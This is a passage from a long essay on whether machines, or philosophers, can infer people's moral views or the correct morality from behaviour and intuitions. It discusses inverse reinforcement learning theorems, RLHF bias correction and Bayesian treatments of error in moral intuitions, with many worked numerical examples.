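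According to Milli and Dragan, a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what lies behind it. Their numerical example can be restated in terms of charity. Three people think aid is required, of whom two give and one makes an excuse. Six think it optional, of whom two make excuses and four refuse outright. One model has people who think aid optional making excuses a third of the time, which is exactly right. Another has them doing so two thirds of the time. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the second does. But if both learners start with even odds on what each person thinks, the learner using the first model remains undecided about anyone who makes an excuse. The learner using the second infers odds of two to one that that person thinks aid optional, which matches the actual proportion among people who make excuses.

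The second learner succeeds because its two errors cancel. Its prior was wrong, since people who think aid is optional are really twice as common, but its figure for excuses was too high, which made up for this. A learner with the correct prior would do best with the correct model, so the example is consistent with wanting an account of people that is accurate in every respect. But it shows that correcting one part of the account can make the inferences worse while other parts remain wrong, and nobody who studies moral behaviour is likely to correct every part at once.

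The advice about teaching also applies to morals. People often set an example for their children or followers, and a learner might wrongly assume that all public conduct is meant to teach. It would then infer that a busy woman who walks past a beggar is teaching that one should not give.

### Trusting some judgements less than others

These studies, from 2019 to 2022, mostly used simulated people in small worlds. By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to language models, which companies train partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The usual method assumes that the judges are Boltzmann-rational with one fixed β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one judgement to the next. A second language model estimates the probability *D* that a judgement reflects a known cognitive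 bias, and the learner sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - D)}},$$

where *t* is the level of suspicion at which trust starts to fall and *k* is how sharply it falls.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases. A typical question of this kind describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more likely than the first. They simulated judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

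| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None on these judgements | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | 1.7% |
| β adjusted for each judgement | 67.6% |

No choice of a fixed β helped, as Skalse and Abate's results would lead one to expect, since changing β only rescales the inferred values. Varying β can do more. Suppose three judgements favour the biased answer and one favours the sound answer, and let the learner use β<sub>b</sub> for the first three and β<sub>s</sub> for the last. The log-probability of the judgements, as a function of the difference *r* in value between the sound answer and the biased one, has a slope at *r* = 0 of

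$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\beta_s - 3\beta_b\right).$$

The learner therefore favours the sound answer if it weights the sound judgement more than three times as heavily as each biased one. By the same reasoning, a learner could infer that the woman who gives three times in ten prefers giving, if it weighted each gift more than 7/3 times as heavily as each refusal.

The method needed only a rough account of people's biases. After a small adjustment based on 20 labelled examples of each bias, the model that detected biases picked out the more biased answer 82% of the time. The method helped more with the biases that this model detected more accurately. Compared with a fixed β, it raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases detected more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four detected less than 55% of the time.

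Horter and colleagues recognise a danger of paternalism in letting a machine decide which of people's stated preferences to believe, but say they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. In Linda's case, probability theory shows which answer is wrong. Fewer moral cases have a standard that settles the matter. Many people will do more to save one child whose name they know than to save several whose names they don't, and someone would have to decide whether this is a bias or part of their morality before a detector could adjust for it.

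### A rough account of weakness of will

If the optimists are right, learning morality from behaviour does not require a perfect model of people. With a roughly correct account of how weakness of will or self-interest interferes with people's principles, we should be able to infer most of what we could with a perfect one.

The example of the woman who gives three times in ten supports this. People who think aid is required actually give 30% of the time, and people who think it is optional give 10% of the time. The learner has the correct rate for the second group but only a guess for the first, and it starts with even odds on which group she belongs to.

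| Assumed rate of giving among people who think aid required | Odds after 10 occasions | Odds after 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 to 1 for "required" | 280,000 to 1 for "required" |
| 30% (correct) | 4.6 to 1 for "required" | 4.7 million to 1 for "required" |
| 40% | 3.7 to 1 for "required" | 540,000 to 1 for "required" |
| 50% | 2.0 to 1 for "required" | 1,260 to 1 for "required" |
| 60% | 1.4 to 1 for "optional" | 20 to 1 for "optional" |

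Any guess between 10% and about 57% leads to the right theory. The learner can overestimate people's willpower by more than half and lose only some confidence. It goes wrong if it ignores weakness of will and expects people always to do what they think they must.

The margin is this wide because the two groups behave quite differently. It would shrink to about four percentage points for the groups that gave 22% and 20% of the time.

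The learner must also have the right kind of account of people's behaviour. The experiments are less reassuring on this point, because Chan and colleagues told their successful learners what kind of irrationality to look for. Suppose a woman gives on 60% of occasions when it costs her a pound, and on 20% when it costs her fifty. Self-interest may be keeping her from a duty that she thinks is the same in both cases, or she may think that the duty lapses when the cost is high. In the first case, a learner with a rough figure for how strongly money tempts people could recover her belief quite well. But the learner could not work out which case is the true one, even from an exact figure for how her giving falls as the cost rises.

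## The view that moral theories should be fitted to intuitions known to contain errors

Moral philosophers work mostly from what people judge about particular cases, and less from what people do. An intuition is a judgement that seems right before anyone has argued for it, such as that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five sick ones. Philosophers look for principles that account for these judgements, and revise the principles or the judgements until the two agree, a process that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Some intuitions are mistaken, so philosophers need an account of how people's judgements go wrong, just as a learner that observes conduct needs a behavioural model.

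### Simpler principles for noisier intuitions

The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares fitting a moral theory with drawing a curve through scattered points. The points are intuitions and the curve is a set of principles. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point, but it will then follow the errors in the points as well as the real trend. Hanson therefore pairs each curve with an error process, which describes how the points scatter around it, and scores the pair by Bayes' rule. The larger the errors we expect, the simpler our principles should be, because large errors make it hard to tell a real bend in the curve from an effect of error.

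Suppose a simple principle starts with odds of 100 to 1 over a rival that adds an exception, and the rival fits three more of our intuitions. If each intuition has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, those three multiply the odds for the rival by

$$\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^3.$$

With an error rate of 10%, this is 729, which puts the rival ahead by about 7 to 1. With an error rate of 30%, it is only 12.7, and the simple principle stays ahead by about 8 to 1.

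In a later post, *Minimal Morality*, Hanson says he thinks the errors are very large, because intuitions vary with how a case is described and differ greatly between people and cultures. So he would trust only the simplest and most consistent pattern in our intuitions, which he takes to be that it is good for people to get what they want if nobody else cares. For example, someone who has dropped a pencil and wants it back should pick it up. From this pattern he reaches a view close to preference utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. He thinks that even rules against killing and lying mostly fit the pattern, since people usually defend them as ways of helping others get what they want.

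The writer Will Wilkinson objected that if people's intuitions are inconsistent, their preferences probably are too. Hanson replied in a comment on his blog that inferring true preferences from noisy actions is much like inferring true morality from noisy intuitions, and that more noise calls for a simpler model. The comparison is good, but it carries over a condition that Skalse and Abate found for Boltzmann learners, that a person's best action must also be her most likely one. For intuitions, the corresponding condition is that people judge each case correctly more often than not.

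Hanson's millions of everyday examples also support less than he needs. Commenters pointed out that the pencil example fits egoism equally well, and Hanson dealt with this by answering that Joe also thinks it good for Ann to get what she wants. But cases where only one person cares about the outcome cannot show how to weigh Joe's wants against Ann's when they conflict, which is where many moral theories disagree.

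On Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why Hanson was so humble about his factual knowledge but so confident in one moral principle. Hanson writes that he is not sure the true morality matches his principle, and that he doesn't trust the intuitions enough to estimate anything much different. But the simplest theory can be the best single guess and still probably be wrong, as it would be if it had a probability of 10% and eighteen more complicated theories had 5% each.

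### Yudkowsky's defence of complicated principles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also discussed the question with Hanson, agrees that a simple model can make better predictions from noisy data even when the truth is complicated. But he thinks we have enough data to support something more complicated than a few short sentences. In the example with the exception, twelve intuitions would outweigh a prior of 100 to 1 even if each had a 40% chance of being wrong, since (0.6/0.4)<sup>12</sup> is about 130. A commenter replied that how complicated a theory the data can support depends on how much information they contain. A billion very noisy observations might contain only as much information as ten clear ones, or as much as a thousand, which would justify a theory with about a thousand adjustable parts.

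Yudkowsky also thinks people underestimate how hard it is to apply simple principles. Someone who tries to reduce morality to four commandments will have to stretch them to cover everything she values. In applying the principles this way, she will reintroduce the errors she had kept out of them.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to compare each new case with similar old ones. The nearest-neighbours method in statistics predicts the value at a new point by averaging, say, the ten nearest observed points, without assuming that the curve has any particular shape. He sees equality before the law as a moral version of this. If we could adjust every decision to the person concerned, we would probably favour our friends and relatives too much, so we write laws down and require similar decisions in similar cases.

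Averaging removes errors that differ from case to case, but the average of ten judgements with the same bias has that bias too. Equality before the law does better only because it already includes a moral assumption, that friendship is irrelevant to whether cases are similar.

### Errors that all lean one way

Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, bases his account of moral method on the difference between random and shared error. He credits Hanson with the comparison to curve-fitting, but thinks it is more than an analogy because he regards intuitions as a kind of data. He assigns credences, or degrees of belief, to complete moral theories and to hypotheses about what causes errors in intuitions, and updates them by Bayes' rule.

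Beckstead describes two compasses. The first is often wrong, but it errs equally often to either side, and its errors are independent. Someone then takes one reading from it and sets a second compass to point in that direction, with some random variation. If σ is the typical size of the random errors and τ is the typical size of the error that all the readings share, the average of *n* readings has an expected squared error of

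$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a typical error is 30 degrees. Averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about 3 degrees for the first compass but leaves it at about 30 for the second, because all of the second compass's readings share the error in the reading used to set it.

Moral intuitions may be like the second compass. Suppose the true moral theory requires us to help people in need wherever they live, while a rival theory requires us to help only those nearby. Because people share a bias towards those nearby, they judge helping a distant stranger to be optional in seven cases out of ten. Three learners each start with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the true theory because it is simpler. The first assumes that 20% of judgements are wrong at random, and the second assumes 40%. The third gives a 50% chance each to the first learner's assumption and to a shared bias that would produce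 seven "optional" judgements in ten whichever theory was true.

| Judgements | Expects 20% random error | Expects 40% random error | Allows for a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 to 1 for the true theory | 198 to 1 for the true theory | 570 to 1 for the true theory |
| 20 | 66 to 1 for the rival | 39 to 1 for the true theory | 640 to 1 for the true theory |
| 50 | a billion to 1 for the rival | 3.3 to 1 for the rival | 800 to 1 for the true theory |
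| 100 | 10<sup>21</sup> to 1 for the rival | 11,000 to 1 for the rival | 940 to 1 for the true theory |

A learner that expects more random error takes longer to reach the wrong conclusion but still reaches it, because the simpler theory's advantage is fixed while the apparent evidence for its rival keeps growing. The third learner ends up with almost the same beliefs it started with. This is a small example of Beckstead's advice that the more bias we expect and the less we know about how to correct for it, the more we should rely on our priors.

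A learner that knew how often people would judge distant help optional under each theory could do better, like the well-informed learner that watched the woman who gives three times in ten. The third learner lacked that knowledge and did well only because its prior favoured the true theory. If it had started at 1,000 to 1 for the rival, it would have ended near those odds. A preference for simple theories can counter a bias, but it can also reinforce one. For example, "Nobody is ever required to give" is simpler than a theory that requires giving when the sacrifice is small, and self-interest may already incline us to believe it.

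Beckstead expects people's moral intuitions to contain a good deal of shared error. Past societies confidently approved of slavery, psychologists have found many biases in moral judgement, and some of our firmest convictions contradict one another. He concludes that a few counterexamples of one kind should not make us reject a theory that otherwise does well. For example, some philosophers reject utilitarianism mainly because they are sure that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. They can invent many variations on this case, but if the same bias affects their judgement of them all, the variations are not independent evidence. Several different kinds of counterexample would be much stronger evidence.

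Beckstead makes an exception for counterexamples that rest on a firm, ordinary judgement and reveal something a theory's supporters had not considered. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, implies that we could improve a hell full of suffering people by adding many others who suffer slightly less. He thinks this gives most people attracted to the theory a very strong reason to give it up.

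### Being choosier about cases

In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers objects to revising a moral theory after every counterexample. A theory is overfitted when its author has adjusted it so closely to the data that it also fits their accidental features. Powers gives the example of Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, but Kant also accepted, as people around him did, that husbands were superior to their wives. To fit this judgement, a theory needs an extra clause that treats husbands and wives differently.

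Powers objects that such clauses are ad hoc. A theory that can gain a clause for any judgement would fit any data, so its success is only weak evidence for it. Powers also argues that the theory makes bad predictions about new cases, for example that unequal incomes for men and women are acceptable too, and that we cannot use it to discover that a judgement was mistaken, because it accommodates mistaken judgements along with sound ones.

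Powers doubts that scientists' remedies for overfitting will help much in ethics. One remedy is to hold back some of the data and test a model on them, but philosophers may not have enough good judgements to spare. Another is to be suspicious of a model that disagrees with most others, but moral theories disagree about exactly the cases we want to settle. Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between otherwise equally good theories, a much smaller role than Hanson gives it.

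Instead, Powers would revise theories mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. For example, the rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates the case of a bystander who can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and the case of someone who can stop the trolley by pushing a man off a bridge. It doesn't clearly generate Frances Kamm's case in which a tractor is also heading for the five and is stopped by the trolley hitting the one person. Powers suggests that a theory of when we may harm one to save many need not accommodate Kamm's case.

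This should reduce the influence of peculiar cases. But cases that come from one simple rule are likely to share a bias, so a philosopher who followed only this advice might fit her theory to many cases that contain the same mistake. Beckstead's preference for different kinds of counterexample protects better against that.

Hanson's 2002 paper also suggests giving less weight to a whole class of suspect intuitions and applying to those cases the principles that fit our other intuitions. He suspects our intuitions about health care because, he argues, our ancestors cared for sick allies partly to show loyalty, and people today are largely unaware of this motive. Giving such intuitions less weight can deal with shared errors that a preference for simplicity would miss, provided we have identified the right class and our other intuitions do not share the same bias.

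### How much a suspect origin should lower our confidence

In philosophy, debunking a belief means arguing that we should doubt it because of where it came from. Shang Long Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, calculates how much our confidence should change. Suppose we are 50% confident in a moral claim before we have the intuition that it is true, and we were 90% likely to have that intuition if the claim is true and 10% likely if it is false. The intuition then multiplies the odds by 9 and raises our confidence to 90%.

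One debunking story is that we could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim was true, perhaps by growing up in a different culture. Another is that we would probably have had it even if the claim was false, because evolution favoured it regardless.

| What we learn about the intuition | Chance of having it if the claim is true | Chance of having it if the claim is false | Resulting confidence |
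|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| We could easily have lacked it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| We would probably have had it anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| It is equally likely either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| It is more likely if the claim is false | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

The second story lowers our confidence more than the first because confidence depends on the ratio of the two chances. Yeo stresses that debunking lowers our confidence but need not leave us agnostic. It also lowers confidence only for people who had given the intuition too much weight. Someone who had trusted it very little might even become more confident on learning how reliable it is.

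Yeo's examples concern a single intuition. If ten people had the intuition independently, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357, and we could be 99.7% confident in the claim, even if the second story was true of each of them. But if evolution gave all ten the same intuition, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one person's intuition, and our confidence should stay at 64%. Wide agreement is therefore a poor defence when the debunking story also explains the agreement.

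The figures are hard to obtain because nobody has a list of moral truths obtained without intuitions, whereas a doctor can measure how often a test goes wrong by giving it to patients whose condition she already knows. Some philosophers also reply to debunkers that if well-being is good, and what helps us reproduce usually promotes well-being, then an evolved moral belief is more likely to be true. Yeo's formula can account for this by letting the evolutionary explanation raise the claim's probability directly, but the size of the increase depends on a moral premise, such as that well-being is good.

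### What justifies an account of error

Hanson and Beckstead both assign priors to pairs, each consisting of a moral theory and a process that produces errors in people's intuitions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity cannot rule out absurd pairs, such as a reversed morality that people reliably get backwards. Their argument may seem to undermine Hanson's and Beckstead's approach.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result would undermine this view if its proponents could rely only on simplicity. But they draw their expectations about error largely from history, psychology and evolution, and Beckstead's priors also include background information and what he calls basic hunches. Once these have roughly established how intuitions go wrong, simplicity is needed only for choosing among moral theories, and the result does not show that it is a bad guide to that choice. The approach then depends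 on whether the account of error is justified.

Contradictions between intuitions provide some justification for thinking that some of them are wrong, even without any view about which. Derek Parfit's best-known example starts with an outcome, A, in which ten billion people have excellent lives. In A+, the same people have the same lives, and ten billion others have lives that are less good but still very good. In B, everyone is equally well off, which is much better for the second group than A+ and worse for the first. Many people judge that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. But if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A+ should be worse than A, which contradicts the first judgment.

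At least one of these four judgements, including the one about what follows from the others, must be false. Their probabilities of being false must therefore add up to at least one, so our average confidence in them should be no more than 75%. This doesn't tell us which judgement to give up. *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests that we can see inconsistent moral choices as consistent preferences plus avoidable error. We could often choose among several consistent sets of preferences, and which choices count as errors would depend on the set we chose.

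Hanson looks for two signs that an intuition is wrong: an origin that depends too much on historical accident, and a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group. He takes these standards from six philosophers and does not defend them further. Our tendency to favour people nearby may show the second sign. But someone who thinks we owe more to our neighbours will say that the intuition is correct and that evolution happened to give us a true belief. Beckstead acknowledges that calling a pattern of judgement a bias is partly a normative claim.

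*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that something counts as a bias only if the person herself endorses that description at some level. Ignoring distant strangers would then be a bias in a woman who regrets it, but not in one who stands by it on reflection. This might identify the morality each woman holds, but it can't show which of them is right. People also make errors about their own higher-order preferences, so a learner would need to model those errors too.

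Beckstead himself tests intuitions against one another. In one study, people preferred a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 to one that would save as many in a camp of 250,000. Beckstead thinks the larger proportion misled them. He points out that shoppers will walk a few blocks to save $50 on a $150 jacket but not on a $2,000 cruise, although the money is worth the same to them. He adds that if proportions mattered morally, Oxfam could strengthen our duty to help refugees just by dividing a large camp into smaller ones, which he finds hard to believe.

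This is a good argument for anyone who trusts the judgement about dividing the camp more than the preference for the smaller camp. It works because the two conflict. If the appeal of large proportions had also convinced us that dividing a camp strengthens our duty, comparing the two judgements would have revealed no mistake.

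## The view that moral theories are too unlike rewards for the results to carry over

Someone could accept every theorem about inferring rewards and still doubt that any applies to learning morality. A reward function summarises what one agent wants. Morality seems to bind people whatever they want, it contains rules and permissions as well as goals, and people argue about it. These differences are real, but most make the learner's problem harder.

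### Held morality and correct morality

The word "values" can mean either what people value or sound ethical principles. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that observation alone can reveal only what people value. They rely on a version of Hume's is-ought gap, which holds that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what is right. For example, even if few people are honest, it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical.

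An extra premise can make such an argument valid, but the obvious premise, that machines ought to reflect the values they observe, is unacceptable. It implies that machines ought to copy the small amount of cheating that most people engage in, and that in some societies they ought to have copied slavery. Designers can keep bad conduct out of the data, but they need ethical principles to decide what to exclude. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. A designer who prevents this by choosing well-behaved pedestrians for it to watch is applying ethical principles that did not come from watching pedestrians.

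None of this troubles a learner that only wants to know what morality people hold. What a woman believes about her duties is a fact about her, and it helps to cause what she does, so the analogy with rewards is close. A learner that wants the correct morality faces a second link, from what is right to what people believe. Write *M* for a possible moral truth and *T* for the theory people hold. Then

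$$P(\text{acts} \mid M) = \sum_T P(\text{acts} \mid T)\,P(T \mid M).$$

The IRL theorems concern only the first factor, the step from what people hold to what they do. The second factor limits what a learner can infer about moral truth from any amount of behaviour. Suppose people have a 0.8 probability of coming to believe that aid is required if it is, and a 0.6 probability if it isn't, because their upbringing encourages the belief either way. A learner that is certain they hold this belief should multiply the odds that it is true by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. A perfect behavioural model and more observations would not raise that figure.

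So a complete solution to IRL would not solve ethics. But anyone who uses people's conduct or judgements as evidence of the correct morality still needs both links. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction also applies to the second link, between what is right and what people believe. Any set of moral beliefs is compatible with any correct morality, given some account of how people form those beliefs. For example, they might have believed the same things whatever was right.

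Kim and colleagues encounter this problem when discussing a program that learned principles from professional ethicists' intuitions. One could defend the program by claiming that experts' intuitions tend to be right, but checking that claim requires first identifying the right principles in some other way.

An AI might also discover moral truths by reasoning. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares objective moral truths to mathematical ones, on which a human, an extraterrestrial and an AI would all agree once they had a correct proof. An AI that reached such truths this way would depart from human values only where those values were mistaken. It would not need to interpret anyone's behaviour, but it would no longer be learning morality from people.

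### Whether the impossibility theorem is Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap, with a person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought". Others use the words the same way. A Future of Life Institute grant to Owain Evans, for work on inferring preferences from choices, is titled *Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is"*.

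But a person's reward function is a fact about that person, and it doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx 2025) treats values as psychological facts. Suppose we learned a man's reward function for certain from his behaviour, and found that he values humiliating his employees. It would not follow that he ought to humiliate them or that anyone ought to help him. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) treats which values a machine should learn as a separate, distinctly ethical problem.

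The two gaps also differ because new facts about Alice can sometimes reveal what she wants, but cannot by themselves show what she ought to want. The theorem is about behaviour, so it does not rule out learning what she wants from other evidence, such as how she reasons at the poker table.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, confuses the question of why people choose as they do with the question of what they ought to choose. He points out that someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a whim, may be conforming or confused, or may be trying to influence the machine observing them. He concludes that no amount of behavioural data can settle what ought to be chosen. The conclusion is correct, but the example doesn't support it, because which of these explanations is true is a factual question.

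Armstrong and Mindermann have a better case when the facts about a person don't settle what that person values. Their normative assumptions include premises about what counts as a mistake, and calling something a mistake is partly a value judgment. In Armstrong's example of the agent with two buttons, knowing everything about the mechanism doesn't settle whether the switch changed the agent's aims or frustrated them. Anyone who picks one of these descriptions in order to help the agent is partly deciding what counts as helping it. The theorem therefore describes an ordinary shortage of evidence when there is a fact about what someone values, and something close to Hume's gap when there isn't.

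### If reflection decides what is right

On some views, there is no moral truth beyond what people would accept on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes one, on which normative truths consist in what agents would agree to under certain conditions of choice. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a more personal view, on which you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value.

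Even if one of these views is true, a learner that identifies people's present beliefs perfectly may still be wrong about what they would accept on reflection, because people may now believe things that they would give up after more thought. These views do exclude what the encyclopedia entry *Constructivism, Moral* calls "deep moral error", in which people choose under ideal conditions and still get morality wrong. Critics think this counts against constructivism, because we can sensibly ask whether even those choices would be correct. But excluding such error makes the second link easier to study. The factor *P(T | M)* now describes how people's present beliefs relate to what they would accept on reflection, and we can gather evidence about that by giving some people time, information and arguments and seeing which beliefs they change.

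A model of human thinking might help with the rest. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning they make good use of limited time and mental effort. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. A learner with this assumption would expect some kinds of mistake more than others and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. It could then try to infer what they would want if they thought harder.

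Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that this assumption also rules out absurd pairs, such as those in which people reliably thwart their own aims. It may, because the idea that people's thinking serves their ends is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered a version in which our biases were good uses of limited thought in our ancestors' environments. They judged it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

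Reflection may also lead the same person to different conclusions. Carlsmith worries that it leaves a person's idealised values indeterminate, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. Suppose the woman who gives three times in ten would decide that aid is required if she first read about the children it saves, but optional if she first read about the dependence it can create. A learner could attribute either theory to her reflective self without error, but not the theory that giving is forbidden.

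Armstrong's post *Learning values, or defining them?* compares the question of whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand. The first has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. In the second, everyone knows what happened, and whether Argentina properly won depends on whether one goes by the referee's decision or the rules. Armstrong thinks that researchers who claim to be learning people's true values are often choosing a definition of them. If so, we can call an inference wrong only after deciding which kind of reflection counts. Until then, Skalse and Abate's distance from the true reward function is undefined.

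### Promises, permissions and incomparable options

Even a learner designed only to find out what morality people hold may go wrong by looking for a reward function. A reward function scores each step separately, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to represent a wish to keep a promise. Suppose a woman hands her neighbour £20. If the state records only who has the money, a learner cannot distinguish repaying a loan from making a gift. Adding past promises to the state would solve this, but someone would have to think of everything in the past that might matter.

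A utility function avoids this difficulty because it can score whole histories. But if nothing limits its form, it can assign 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else, like the reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann paired with their greedy planner.

Moral theories also make distinctions that a ranking does not contain, such as the one between required and optional acts. Two people may both think it better to give £1,000 than £100, and £100 than nothing, while one thinks the first £100 is required and the other thinks all giving is optional. The same reward function describes both people's rankings.

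Prohibitions cause a similar problem. If someone thinks she must not kill one person to prevent two murders, a reward function that gives each killing a large negative value misrepresents her view, since it makes two killings worse than one. A learner could instead penalise only the killings she commits herself. But a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty, and she may deny that any benefit could justify killing.

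Kim and colleagues discuss a real analysis that could miss such a rule. The Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, has collected more than 30 million answers. The analysts assumed that people decide as utilitarians, and inferred how much utility they attach to, for example, saving a young person over an old one. A man who thinks a car must never swerve into anyone leaves it on course whoever is in the way, so a learner that considers only the victims' characteristics will conclude that he doesn't care who dies.

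Some options may not be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not think they are equally good. If so, she might still prefer neither when offered a small payment to move, although she would certainly rather move with the payment than without it.

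Suppose she is equally likely to stay or move, whether or not moving comes with the payment, but chooses moving with the payment over moving without it 95% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that observes choices between each pair of options equally often has to place all three on one scale. Its best fit puts moving with the payment about 1.3 above moving without it, and staying halfway between.

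| Choice | How often she makes it | What the learner's best fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with the payment over staying | 50% | 66% |
| Staying over moving without the payment | 50% | 66% |
| Moving with the payment over moving without it | 95% | 79% |

As the record grows, the learner becomes certain that staying is better for her than moving unpaid and worse than moving with the payment, although she has no such ranking.

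These are good reasons not to model morality as a reward function. But a learner that does so has left the true theory out of its hypotheses, which is misspecification, so the examples are cases of the problem the results describe. Neither Bayes' rule nor Berk's theorem requires the hypotheses to be reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem also holds for theories of any form, because a planner that ignores its input can ignore a list of duties just as it can ignore a reward. Even their reversed pair has a counterpart, in which "required" and "forbidden" swap and "permitted" stays the same. Results that depend on the arithmetic of rewards, such as the STARC distance and the theorem about discount factors, do not carry over directly.

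A learner could also use a richer format than a single reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss temporal logics, which can represent lasting commitments; rewards with several components, which a person need not always weigh against each other; and deontic logics, formal systems for working out which duties follow from others. For narrow decisions such as buying groceries, they think people do trade their values off and a single reward function is good enough.

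Armstrong concedes in *Preferences over non-rewards* that his division into planner and reward is too simple. People care how a situation came about, for example, and resent it more if someone manipulated them into it.

But richer formats make more theories fit the same behaviour. If a woman has refused every bribe so far, she may think taking bribes is absolutely forbidden, or she may have a price that nobody has offered. A learner that could represent only finite prices would rule out the first possibility from the start, though it might be the true one.

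Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that no correct weights exist for comparing values such as liberty and equality. He argues that keeping the values separate in a model only postpones the weighing, because a machine must eventually do one thing, and to choose it needs weights, an arbitrary pick or a human decision. This is a serious difficulty for a machine that has to act, but a learner used only to identify someone's moral theory can report that the theory leaves the choice open.

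### What people say about their reasons

People state principles, explain their decisions and criticise one another, while the usual IRL learner only observes what they do. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a preference shows only that someone ranks one thing above another. A person's reasons draw on concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate an act, and they show how her judgement might extend to new cases. A woman who refuses to give a beggar money may well buy him a sandwich if she refused because she thinks he will spend the money on drink, but probably won't if she refused because she thinks people should support themselves.

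Criticism can supply evidence that a person's own conduct does not. Consider again the woman who gives less often when it costs her more, either because self-interest keeps her from a duty or because she thinks the duty lapses. What she says about other people might show which, because their money does not tempt her. Suppose a learner expects her to criticise people who refuse to give £50 on 70% of occasions if she thinks the duty still holds, and on 20% if she thinks it has lapsed. She criticises five people out of eight. The odds that she thinks the duty holds rise by a factor of

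$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^5 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^3 \approx 28.$$

But like an expression of guilt, speech is behaviour, and interpreting it requires a model of how sincere people are and how well they know themselves. If people tend to excuse in others what they would do themselves, she might criticise refusals only 25% of the time even if she thought the duty held. The same five criticisms would then multiply the odds by only 2.5.

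Asking whether she meant what she said does not remove the need for a model. Armstrong considers training a machine on statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, but points out in *Normative assumptions* that the labels are human statements too. A man who says that he is not racist, and then that he was telling the truth, may be wrong both times. If other people supply the labels, the learner judges his biases using labels that reflect theirs.

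A machine could instead learn the normative assumptions people already make about each other, and use those. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* objects that these assumptions are no easier to extract than people's preferences, since behaviour doesn't identify either.

Petersen would count what people say about themselves, and how they coach a learner, as further behaviour, which other evidence can outweigh. This seems right, and speech is still very useful on this view, because a learner can use a stated reason to choose what to test. If the woman who mentioned drink also refuses to buy the beggar a sandwich, drink was probably not her real reason. A learner that had only watched her refuse money might never have thought to check whether she would buy food instead.

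Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories on which reasons usually justify what people do and seldom cause it. If those theories are true, reasons are poor evidence of what motivates people. They may still be good evidence of the principles people are willing to defend, which is one thing we might mean by their morality.

### Inferring some values from others

A learner might also need less behaviour than the theorems suggest, because people's values support one another. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx gives the value of an outcome *o* to a person as

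$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

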